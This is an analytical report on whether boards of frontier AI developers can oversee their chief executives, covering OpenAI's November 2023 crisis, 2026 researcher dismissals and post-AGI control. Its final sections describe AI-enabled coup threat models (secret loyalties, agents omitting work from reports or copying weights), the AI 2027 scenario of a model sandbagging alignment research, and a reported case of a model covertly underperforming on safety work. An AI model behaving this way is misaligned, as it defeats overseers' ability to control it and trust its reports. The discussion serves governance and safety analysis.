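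If AI also makes the chief executive better at her own work, the company can gain overall, but it still ends up with a friendlier board. Giving directors their own AI reduces this effect, but reverses it only if AI helps them considerably more than it helps her.

Ferreira and Li did not test this theory on real boards. They cite an experiment by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) in which people who could get an AI's answer largely stopped saying "I don't know". These people answered more questions but got a smaller share right, and their confidence rose sharply. If executives react the same way, they may not notice that they need the board's help.

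The problem may be worse at frontier developers than in the model. Their chief executives can consult strong AI systems before the public can. Many of their directors come from other fields, so their advice on a research question may be of little help. If the directors in the illustration solved only 20% of problems, the same share as the AI, the chief executive would have no reason to consult a board that might replace her. By this reasoning, directors who understand AI research, such as Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano at OpenAI, are valuable partly because executives have more to gain from talking to them.

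But the model covers requests for help, and a chief executive who has already decided to release an AI system may not want any. Telling the board about a failed safety test can only slow her down, so the board needs sources for such news that do not depend on her willingness to share it.

### What OpenAI's directors did not hear before November 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors, gave examples on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024.

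Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said nobody told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the directors learned of it on Twitter. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who later joined the board, replied in *The Economist* that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

Both accounts can be true. Few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be a hit, so Altman's silence is weak evidence that he was hiding it. But it became the company's most important product launch and changed how fast the whole industry moved. OpenAI evidently had no rule that would have required telling the board about it. A promise to brief directors on "major" releases would not fully solve this, because managers decide beforehand which releases are major.

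The examples about safety approvals are more serious. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed new uses of OpenAI's models. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. By Hagey's account, the directors found out because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

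Toner also said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young AI companies, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Hagey reported that a director first heard about a problem with the fund at a dinner party. OpenAI said it had put the fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to set it up, that the arrangement was always temporary, and that he had no financial stake in the fund. He gave up control of it in 2024. Even if he had no financial stake, the directors needed to know who owned the fund to judge his independence.

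In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had written a 52-page memo for the company's independent directors accusing Sam Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director when he wrote it. He testified that many of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had relied on second-hand accounts of some events without checking them with the people involved.

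His testimony shows what the directors were reading, but it does not prove every claim in the memo. They had no reliable official source, so they relied on one executive's summary of what another executive had collected. Even if most of the summary was right, it was a poor basis for the most important decision they would make.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, examining more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Taylor and Summers said they had found him highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact.

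That is useful evidence about Altman's behaviour towards the new board, but it does not contradict the specific examples. Reviewers can find that nobody had to be fired without settling whether directors received accurate information about safety approvals. OpenAI did not publish the full review. The public record supports the conclusion that the directors missed several things they needed to know and learned some of them by luck. It is much less clear how much of this Altman intended.

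### The researchers dismissed in October 2026

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

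The three answered in a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny working with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also deny leaking information for a news article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and say the article damaged their work.

Their accounts of what happened differ:

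- **Korbak** was the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had objected to the manner of his communications with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The letter says that OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies during the investigation and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
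- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he discussed this with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- **Wang** had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, and it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

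The letter also mentions a rumour about a shared "board-level memo". The three say that OpenAI never raised this with them and that the assumption behind it is mistaken.

OpenAI may have had good reasons to act. Investigators of a cyberattack handle information that could help other attackers, and a company cannot let each employee decide what to send outside. The three also have an interest in defending their conduct. An outsider would need to see the messages to METR, the rules in force when Korbak sent them, and the email system's access logs to judge the dispute.

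The effect on directors depends only partly on who is right. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to do things that had been normal at OpenAI until the week before. This is their impression, as they offered no survey or named witnesses, but it is plausible. Employees who do not know which conversation got someone dismissed will probably have fewer conversations. Some of the ones they avoid might have been with directors, as Balesni says his were.

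These researchers also worked on subjects the SSC especially needs to understand. Korbak had studied why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. Balesni worked on tests of whether models behave as intended. Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases. OpenAI had invited the SSC to read the safety cases less than two weeks before OpenAI announced her dismissal.

The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to avoid making its models any harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help even if OpenAI was right about all three people, because it could then punish real breaches without frightening everyone else.

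### Whistleblowers, outside evaluators and the board's own staff

A whistleblower channel lets an employee bypass a manager who does not want to pass on bad news. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a suspected violation and commits the company to investigating. Under California's SB 53, anonymous reports also reach directors, but on a quarterly schedule, which is slow when a training run is under way.

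SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. It does not clearly protect someone who takes the same concern to a private evaluator such as METR, a gap that matters in a case like Korbak's.

Whistleblowers may know only part of what a company is doing. Before GPT-4's release, OpenAI asked an outsider to probe the model. He found that it would help plan a terrorist attack, and that a supposedly safer version was almost the same. He urged an OpenAI director to try the model, but later decided that the company had been doing much more safety work than he had seen. Directors should look into a warning like his themselves, but not treat it as proof.

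Outside evaluators can look more systematically, but Korbak and colleagues worry that OpenAI will use the dismissals to narrow the access that Altman promised them in September. The evaluators' value to a board also depends on whom they report to. A good model is the rule for American listed companies, which requires the board's audit committee, not management, to hire and oversee the outside auditor. If the SSC chose OpenAI's evaluators and received their findings first, managers could not soften the report or quietly end the contract. The evaluators would still need managers' cooperation to access the company's systems.

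Directors could also hire their own technical staff. The OpenAI Foundation says the SSC governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, which is far too much for a few part-time members to follow closely. Three or four researchers working only for the committee could read each safety case and dissent report, sit in on the Safety Advisory Group's meetings, and check monitoring records they select. They would cost little compared with monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

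Adams and Ferreira's theory suggests that executives who feel watched may say less in meetings and put less in writing. Directors would then miss valuable information, particularly early and half-formed worries. But staff with direct access to test results and logs can find out a good deal without anyone confiding in them. The usual risk is that such staff come to see things as the managers do, so the committee should set their pay and decide whether they keep their jobs.

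Of these remedies, giving the board its own staff would probably help most, since they could make sense of what whistleblowers and evaluators send. A developer could hire such staff within months, without waiting for a new law.

### What companies could disclose

Outsiders can read the policies but seldom learn when a director heard about a particular danger. Companies could publish much of what is missing as dates and counts, without revealing how their models work:

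- For each new frontier model, the date on which directors first received its dangerous-capability results, and the dates on which training, internal use and release began.
- The date on which the SSC learned of the warning signs of June 27 and July 4, 2026, before the Hugging Face attack became public, and who told it.
- The number of dissent reports and vetoes under OpenAI's new training guidelines, and how many reached the SSC without its asking.
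- The findings of OpenAI's investigation into the three researchers, with sensitive details removed, and whether the SSC examined them.
- At Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the name of whoever approves internal use of a new model, and whether any director hears about it first.

The June and July dates would be the most revealing, because they would show whether the SSC knew about the warnings before the attack. If it knew and let the tests continue, it misjudged them. If it found out only after the attack, better directors would not have helped, and OpenAI needs to fix how it reports to them.

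Stockholders might obtain some of this themselves. Delaware narrowed their right to inspect company records in 2025, but they can still seek board minutes and the materials that directors received, which would show what a board knew. An Anthropic or Alphabet stockholder would need a proper purpose, such as credible grounds for suspecting wrongdoing. Stockholders probably can't get the SSC's papers this way, because the committee belongs to a charity with no stockholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are better placed to ask for those papers.

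## Does a board's decision hold when staff and investors oppose it?

OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 is still the clearest test of whether a frontier developer's board can uphold an unpopular decision. The directors had learned enough about Altman to want a different chief executive, and they had the legal power to appoint one. They dismissed him on a Friday, but by the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back.

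### Five days in November 2023

The charity that controlled OpenAI had six directors. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three independent directors who owned no OpenAI shares: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Three more directors had left earlier that year and nobody had replaced them, so four votes were enough to remove Altman.

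On the night of Thursday, November 16, the four told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would take over the next day. GeekWire examined more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and found that Murati warned Microsoft ten to fifteen minutes before Altman found out. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power, but it had no seat on the board.

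Altman learned of his dismissal at noon on Friday, Pacific time, and the public learned of it immediately afterwards. OpenAI (2023) said only that his lack of candour had hindered the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities", and gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman as chair. He and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, resigned that day. The dismissal also put in doubt a sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $80 billion. The venture firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead the purchase.

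By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the paperwork for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole OpenAI team and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost roughly $25 billion, or around $32 million for each of about 770 employees.

On Sunday Altman returned to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, but the board replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Microsoft was preparing to do well whichever side won. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft and wrote that he looked forward to working with Shear.

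The directors looked for a partner of their own. Sutskever later testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about a merger, according to Drew in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The merger did not happen, and Microsoft could probably have blocked it anyway, because its investment gave it the right to approve or reject a merger.

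The employees' letter began circulating on Monday. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* counted more than 500 signatures at first. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. The signers wanted the directors to reinstate Altman and Brockman, appoint new independent directors and resign. They said they might otherwise join Microsoft, which had promised all of them jobs. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

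Investors were considering a lawsuit to force the board to reverse its decision, and rivals were trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers. The three directors who had not changed sides were still resisting on Monday night.

On Tuesday Altman and Microsoft's executives discussed candidates for the next board by text message, and the names became public at the 2026 trial. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's technology chief gave Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no", and that Nadella objected to her and one other candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Altman eventually proposed D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella testified that Altman started the discussions and that the board could have ignored Nadella's views.

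OpenAI announced the settlement that night. Altman returned as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman got his board seat back, and Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, so one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman helped choose the next directors. A week later, Altman and Taylor told staff that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the new board. Altman added that OpenAI had not lost any employees.

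### The law firm's review

Taylor and Summers chose WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal and supervised its work. Altman had proposed both men as directors, which is a reason for caution about the result. But Microsoft's president had warned Altman that Summers was "so mercurial" that putting him on the board was too risky.

OpenAI's published summary of WilmerHale's review was more favourable to the old board than the board's critics tend to remember. WilmerHale found that the directors had accurately described their reasons in public and acted within their broad discretion. They had expected Altman's dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale faulted them for rushing, giving key stakeholders no notice, and failing to conduct a full inquiry or let Altman respond to their concerns.

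The firm's finding that Altman's conduct did not require his removal only weakly vindicates him, because very little conduct obliges a board to dismiss anyone. Boards often replace chief executives they no longer trust, and the firm agreed that the board had lost trust in Altman. The new directors nevertheless expressed full confidence in him and put him back on the board. They also elected Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested in the November texts.

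### What the Musk trial added

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission, and the case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Several people involved in Altman's dismissal testified under oath in the case.

McCauley testified in a recorded deposition that the directors were concerned about Altman's resistance to oversight, about lies, and about complaints from senior leaders. She believed the board she joined was "structured to resist pressure from investors", but its members came to doubt what Altman, the chief executive, was telling them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her account that, after the dismissal, the directors heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

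Murati, whom the board had picked to replace Altman, testified that he told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's dishonesty, and he had discussed removing him with Murati "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

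Nadella called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city". Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he had asked directors for specifics and never got a clear answer. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the directors Nadella had suggested had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he did not think safety was the problem.

Musk sued to have $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure undone, according to Fortune (2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that nine jurors took two hours to decide he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on May 18 and dismissed his claims, including one against Microsoft. The jurors therefore did not decide the merits, and the court made no finding on whether Altman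 had misled his board. The testimony is still useful, but it came mostly from people with grievances or a large financial interest, and Musk's lawyers selected many of the documents to support his case.

### Why the decision did not last

There are four main explanations for the reversal, and more than one of them could be true.

One explanation is that the directors had too little leverage. They could dismiss Altman, but they could not make anybody work for his successor. Microsoft had jobs and computers for the staff, and rights to OpenAI's technology. Musk's complaint, reposted by HackerNoon, quotes Nadella on what would happen if OpenAI disappeared: "we have the compute, we have the data, we have everything". Nearly all the staff signed the letter within three days, before they had seen any evidence about Altman. This suggests that they cared more about the company's future than about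 the board's reasons.

Nobody tested the threat, however. In the letter, which InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes, employees wrote that they "may choose to resign", but signing it did not commit them to doing so. The directors were reportedly prepared to find out how many people would leave, but they settled first.

Another explanation is that the board explained itself badly. The directors had Sutskever's memo, but OpenAI's leaders never received any written evidence, according to the employees' letter. A fuller account might have won some of them over. But it might not have worked, because Sutskever and Murati, who knew the evidence best, both signed the letter. The day he signed, Sutskever wrote that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it. He seems to have changed his mind about the decision's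 consequences, but he was still criticising Altman's conduct under oath in 2026.

The directors may also have prepared too little. They gave Murati less than a day's notice, had no permanent successor and made no arrangement with Microsoft. They had a reason for secrecy, since more warning would have given Altman more time to organise. But they could have found a successor and drafted an answer to the obvious question about employees' shares without telling Altman.

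The board may also have been wrong to dismiss Altman, in which case the revolt corrected a mistake. OpenAI was thriving, its employees wanted him back, and an outside law firm later found that the board did not have to remove him. But the employees could not weigh evidence they had not seen, and three people who worked closely with Altman have since described similar behaviour under oath. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, said a nonprofit's board may properly discharge a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, which makes the dismissal defensible but not necessarily wise.

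These explanations lead to different expectations for the next board that tries.

| Main reason for the reversal | What another board in the same position should expect |
|---|---|
| Too little leverage | It will lose even with a strong case, unless staff have nowhere comparable to go |
| A poor explanation | It can win by showing staff and investors its evidence on the first day |
| Too little preparation | It can win if a successor, the main supplier and a plan for employees' shares are ready beforehand |
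| A mistake on the merits | It will keep its staff if the chief executive has done something plainly serious, such as hiding a failed safety test |

The staff's leverage probably mattered most, because within two days Microsoft had made it possible for them to leave with almost nothing to lose. A better-prepared board might still have made use of those two days.

### A bargaining example

An invented example shows how equity, outside jobs and access to the model each affect what a dismissal costs.

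Suppose every employee of a laboratory holds unvested shares that will be worth $10 million if a planned share sale goes ahead. The board dismisses the chief executive, buyers hesitate, and the shares are now worth $2 million to anyone who stays. People who leave forfeit them. A rival with plenty of computing power offers the same salaries and some of its own stock, and moving costs each person the equivalent of $1 million in trouble and uncertainty. If *R* is the value of the rival's stock, *C* the cost of moving and *S* the value of staying, an employee gains by leaving when

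*R* − *C* > *S*.

The directors care about the mission. They score the laboratory at 100 under the old chief executive and 120 under a new one with the staff intact. If the staff leave, the score is *X*. With a probability *p* of a walkout, standing firm is better than giving in when

120(1 − *p*) + *Xp* > 100, or equivalently *p* < 20/(120 − *X*), as long as *X* is below 100.

*X* depends largely on who holds the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If the rival already has a right to use them, the staff can continue the same research there under the same chief executive, outside the board's control, and *X* might then be 40. If only the laboratory has them, the rival must train a model from scratch while the board hires replacements, and *X* might be 80.

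| Situation | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Do staff leave? | Highest walkout risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival matches the $10 million and has the weights | $2 million | $9 million | Yes | 25% |
| Rival matches the $10 million but lacks the weights | $2 million | $9 million | Yes | 50% |
| Rival offers $2 million in stock and has the weights | $2 million | $1 million | Only if they expect most colleagues to | 25% |
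| Rival matches and has the weights, but the laboratory guarantees the $10 million | $10 million | $9 million | No | 25% |

A board that keeps the weights can take twice as much risk, but keeping them doesn't help if staff are certain to leave. Guaranteeing the share sale would help more, because it would give staff a financial reason to stay even though the rival matches their stock. But the guarantee would cost $7.7 billion for 770 people, and the investors who could lend that much may want the chief executive back.

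Under the weak offer, of only $2 million in stock, employees may all stay or nearly all leave. Each would rather stay if the others do. But if nearly everyone else leaves, shares in the empty laboratory are worth nothing, and even the weak offer is better. Employees therefore act on what they expect their colleagues to do, which is why a public count of signatures can be powerful. Once 500 of 770 people have signed, a colleague who thinks the dismissal was fair may sign too.

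If *X* were above 100, the board should stand firm even if everybody left. OpenAI's employees alleged that the directors took roughly this position by telling the company's leaders that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. A charity could coherently believe this if a dangerous project would end with the company, but in 2023 the project would probably have continued at Microsoft.

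The example leaves out loyalty to Altman, honest disagreement about the dismissal, and some employees' commitment to the mission, which can be as strong as the directors'. It also assumes that directors have no money at stake. OpenAI's three independent directors had none, and they held out longest. Sutskever, who switched sides, told the court in 2026 that his stake was by then worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). His switch alone is very weak evidence that money was the reason for it.

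Some of these conditions have changed since 2023. Microsoft still has a licence to OpenAI's technology, but it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider, GeekWire reported. OpenAI therefore depends less on one supplier. It is also worth roughly ten times as much as it was then, so a rival would need far more than $25 billion to match what OpenAI's staff might lose. At Anthropic, employees can sell vested shares on the stock market once any restrictions end, so they do not need a friendly chief executive to arrange a sale. All of this should make a mass exit harder to organise than in 2023, though a falling share price could still turn staff against the board.

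### When outside limits held

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more success opposing OpenAI's management than the company's own board did. In May 2025, under pressure from them, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the charity's control of the business. In a compromise, the attorneys general accepted other parts of the restructuring.

The attorneys general were in a stronger position than OpenAI's directors had been in 2023. Employees could not put pressure on them by threatening to leave for Microsoft, and investors could not replace them. Delay also helped them, because OpenAI wanted to complete a transaction and they only had to block it. The directors had needed hundreds of people to keep working under a new leader, starting on Monday morning. The Musk trial added little evidence on this point because Judge Gonzalez Rogers barred most questions about the attorneys general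 to two of the main witnesses.

The same difference should help OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. If the committee halts a release for a few weeks, staff keep their jobs, their chief executive and most of the value of their shares, so few have a reason to revolt. The committee's chair testified that nobody pushed back against its two requests for a delay, which fits this. A year-long halt, with rivals pulling ahead, would put the committee in a position much more like the 2023 board's.

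### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop limits on the use of its technology, despite pressure from the government and some of its investors. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed it to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but Dario Amodei, the chief executive, insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defence officials replied that the exceptions were unnecessary because those uses were already illegal, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*.

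On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon shortly afterwards. Anthropic's formal notice followed on March 4. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen (2026) called this an unprecedented move against an American company. The government was also considering an order to compel Anthropic's cooperation.

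More than 200 venture investors had put over $60 billion into Anthropic, half of it in the previous month, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). Some disliked Amodei's hard line, and two venture firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted other investors to look for a way out. Others were calm because the contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of annual revenue, according to Fortune (2026). The larger danger was that the designation would drive away other customers. ARY News' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that an industry group whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about using such a designation in a procurement dispute.

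Anthropic kept its limits, but public accounts name Amodei as the person who decided, and neither the board nor the Long-Term Benefit Trust has a documented role. The directors may well have discussed the decision and supported him, but nobody has published a vote, a resolution or a statement by the trustees. The trust's appointees did not hold a majority of board seats until April.

The 2026 dispute is therefore good evidence that a developer can resist investors and a powerful customer when its chief executive wants to, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the board could resist the chief executive. In 2023 the chief executive had the staff and investors on his side, and the board lost. In 2026 a chief executive stood firm against the government while some of his investors wanted a compromise, and he kept his position. Both outcomes are what we would expect if the chief executive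 usually wins, whatever the charter provides.

### A contested decision, or a promise made in advance

The best new evidence would be a decision that a board made under one of the present structures against the chief executive's wishes, and that still held six months later. At OpenAI, the committee might halt a release that Altman had publicly scheduled. At Anthropic, the four directors elected by the trust might outvote the three elected by the founders. Outsiders would need to know who objected and what they threatened to do. A delay that management readily accepted would be weak evidence, as would a dismissal after a scandal that had already turned the staff against their leader.

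Companies could also make resistance harder before any dispute begins. A chief executive could sign a promise that, if the board dismissed him, he would not ask employees to leave, negotiate jobs for them elsewhere or ask suppliers to help him get reinstated. Altman's phone calls and his texts with Microsoft would probably have broken such a promise.

In California, a company would find it difficult to stop departing staff from joining a competitor or recruiting former colleagues, because the law voids most noncompete agreements and courts have struck down many promises not to recruit. A paid notice period of perhaps three months is more promising, because people owe the company loyalty while they are still employees. The company could also make severance pay depend on cooperation, although losing it would matter little to a billionaire.

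A promise from the laboratory's main computing supplier may be worth more. A cloud company could agree to keep providing computing power whoever runs the laboratory, and to give up its rights to the model weights if it hires a large part of the staff within a year of a dismissal. In 2023, such an agreement would have left Altman and any colleagues who joined him at Microsoft without the models they had been building. The supplier would want something in return, such as a lower price for shares in the laboratory, and a board has the best chance of securing the agreement while negotiating the next computing contract.

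## Could a board still direct strategy after AGI?

A board that secures the support of its staff and computing supplier in advance might win its next dispute with a chief executive, but this assumes the laboratory still runs on people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, would weaken that assumption. It may arrive soon. According to Not For Private Gain, Sam Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported that OpenAI described its September release of GPT-6 Astra as the beginning of the "AGI era".

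### What changes when AI does the research

By mid-August, OpenAI's AI agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents' total hours had been lower than the humans'. Running time does not measure useful work, though, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. People also still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

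OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Christiano, however, interprets the forecast as meaning that AI will be capable enough to fully automate AI research within 18 months. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) estimated a more than 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement.

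If Christiano is right that six months of fully automated research could achieve more than research has in the nine years since 2017, research would move at least 18 times as fast as its average over those years. The table applies that multiple to some delays that boards and companies now accept.

| Delay | Where it occurs today | Equivalent at the 2017–2026 average pace |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | OpenAI's deadline for staff to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity | 9 hours |
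| 1 week | Time OpenAI took to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face | 4 months |
| 6.5 weeks | Average gap between Alphabet's board meetings in 2025 | 2¼ years |
| 3 months | Longest gap between staff safety reports to directors under California's SB 53 | 4½ years |

A board that met quarterly would be like one that last met in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The size of the speedup is speculative, and Christiano calls his own forecast extremely uncertain. Shortages of computing power could keep it much smaller. But even at three times the old pace, nine months' worth of progress would happen between quarterly meetings. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) expects an "unprecedentedly rapid series of decisions" about training and deploying more capable systems.

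Automation also weakens employees' power to refuse orders. OpenAI's staff defeated the board in 2023 because the company could not run without them. If AI systems could do the work of the people who left, a board could keep to its decision even if all the staff walked out. A chief executive whose staff walked out in protest at him could do the same, so control of the company would depend on whose instructions the AI systems follow.

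People who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could replace the people who refuse. The paper describes three dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems trained to have secret loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

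A developer's board could lose control in the same ways, long before anyone threatened a government. A chief executive could have AI agents leave a project out of their reports to directors. An engineer could train a secret loyalty into one model, which might pass it on while helping to train the next. Executives with sole access to the strongest model for several months could use it to plan their side of a boardroom dispute, while the directors would have only their lawyers to help them.

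Davidson and colleagues recommend rules that stop models from helping with a coup, audits for secret loyalties, and shared access to powerful systems. A board could share access by requiring that its own staff or outside evaluators get each new model on the same day as executives.

### The closest published test

There may be no published test designed for a corporate board after AGI. The closest is probably the third question that Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to answer in public: "What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?" They distinguish technical control, meaning whether anyone can monitor and stop a system, from institutional control. Institutional control requires identifiable people with the "information, authority, independence and time" to decide that the technical means should be used.

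As with the other two questions, an answer passes only if it gives a named person, a date, a measurable number and a way to stop. Somebody must have used that way to stop or tested it "under independent observation", or the answer must honestly say that neither has happened.

This is a test of disclosure more than of control. A company could pass by admitting that nobody had ever tried its off switch. The test also leaves out some of what a board would need, such as the power to replace a chief executive who ignores it. The five questions below cover more of those needs. Some come from published proposals, and the rest are inferences from what has happened to boards so far.

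### Can the board remove the chief executive?

OpenAI's reversal in 2023 is the obvious reason to ask this question. In a 2025 online discussion of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one critic thought Anthropic was the best governed of the companies trying to build AGI, but credited its executives rather than the trust. The critic wanted Dario Amodei to tell staff clearly that he would not manoeuvre aggressively against the board or the trust if they tried to remove him, and that employees should not help anyone undermine the board's power.

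The critic reasoned that Amodei gets much of his power from his employees' loyalty, so he would give up some of that power by making a promise of this kind. Outsiders could not verify a promise made only inside the company. A public one would be harder to break, since employees and journalists could quote it back to him.

After AGI, a dismissed chief executive who kept his access for even a few hours could tell AI agents to copy the model weights or lock out his successor. A board should therefore know in advance who would cancel that access, how long it would take, and who would control the agents in the meantime. The company could rehearse this without dismissing anyone. One test would be to complete the rehearsal in front of outside observers, though this test is inferred from OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 and is not a published standard.

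### Can it understand the research without relying on management?

Anthropic was the only one of twelve companies in which Stelling and colleagues found a clear oversight body outside the board of directors. That may explain why people who want a board ready for AGI have paid so much attention to its trust. The critic of 2025 made several requests on this subject:

- A technical expert would report to the trustees regularly. Ideally the trust would employ this person, so that Anthropic could not fire them, and they would own no shares in the company. Their name would be public.
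- The trust would hire more full-time staff who are independent of the company.
- At least one trustee would work full-time, and spend much of that time talking to employees and outside experts.
- The trust would choose new directors without telling management or the existing board until it had decided. The critic thought this would be very costly and was not sure about recommending it.

A defender of the trust replied that trustees already had meaningful oversight through the safety reports they received and their say in policy changes. The defender thought many critics don't know how boards normally work or why people design them that way. The critic accepted that the trust might be behaving like a normal body of its kind, but thought this would be "dramatically insufficient" for AI that transforms society.

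Most bodies that oversee a company work part-time and rely on reports from managers. Most companies survive this, but they don't expect their main product to start redesigning itself. An independent expert would cost Anthropic almost nothing, and the main risk is that executives would talk less freely in front of one. But Ferreira and Li's theory suggests that executives will tell directors less anyway if they can get private advice from a strong AI system.

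*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, imagines a decision that could be hard even for well-informed people. An Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials oversees a fictional American developer. With a Chinese rival close behind, the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, an AI system that does most of the company's research. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. It does sloppy work on alignment research, and it does better on some of these tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been holding back.

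In one ending of AI 2027, the committee keeps using Agent-4, whose successors eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and people stay in control. Fiction can't show how a real committee would vote, but the ambiguous evidence this one faces is realistic. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly done worse work on safety research, so any AI-assisted safety studies that directors rely on may be poor.

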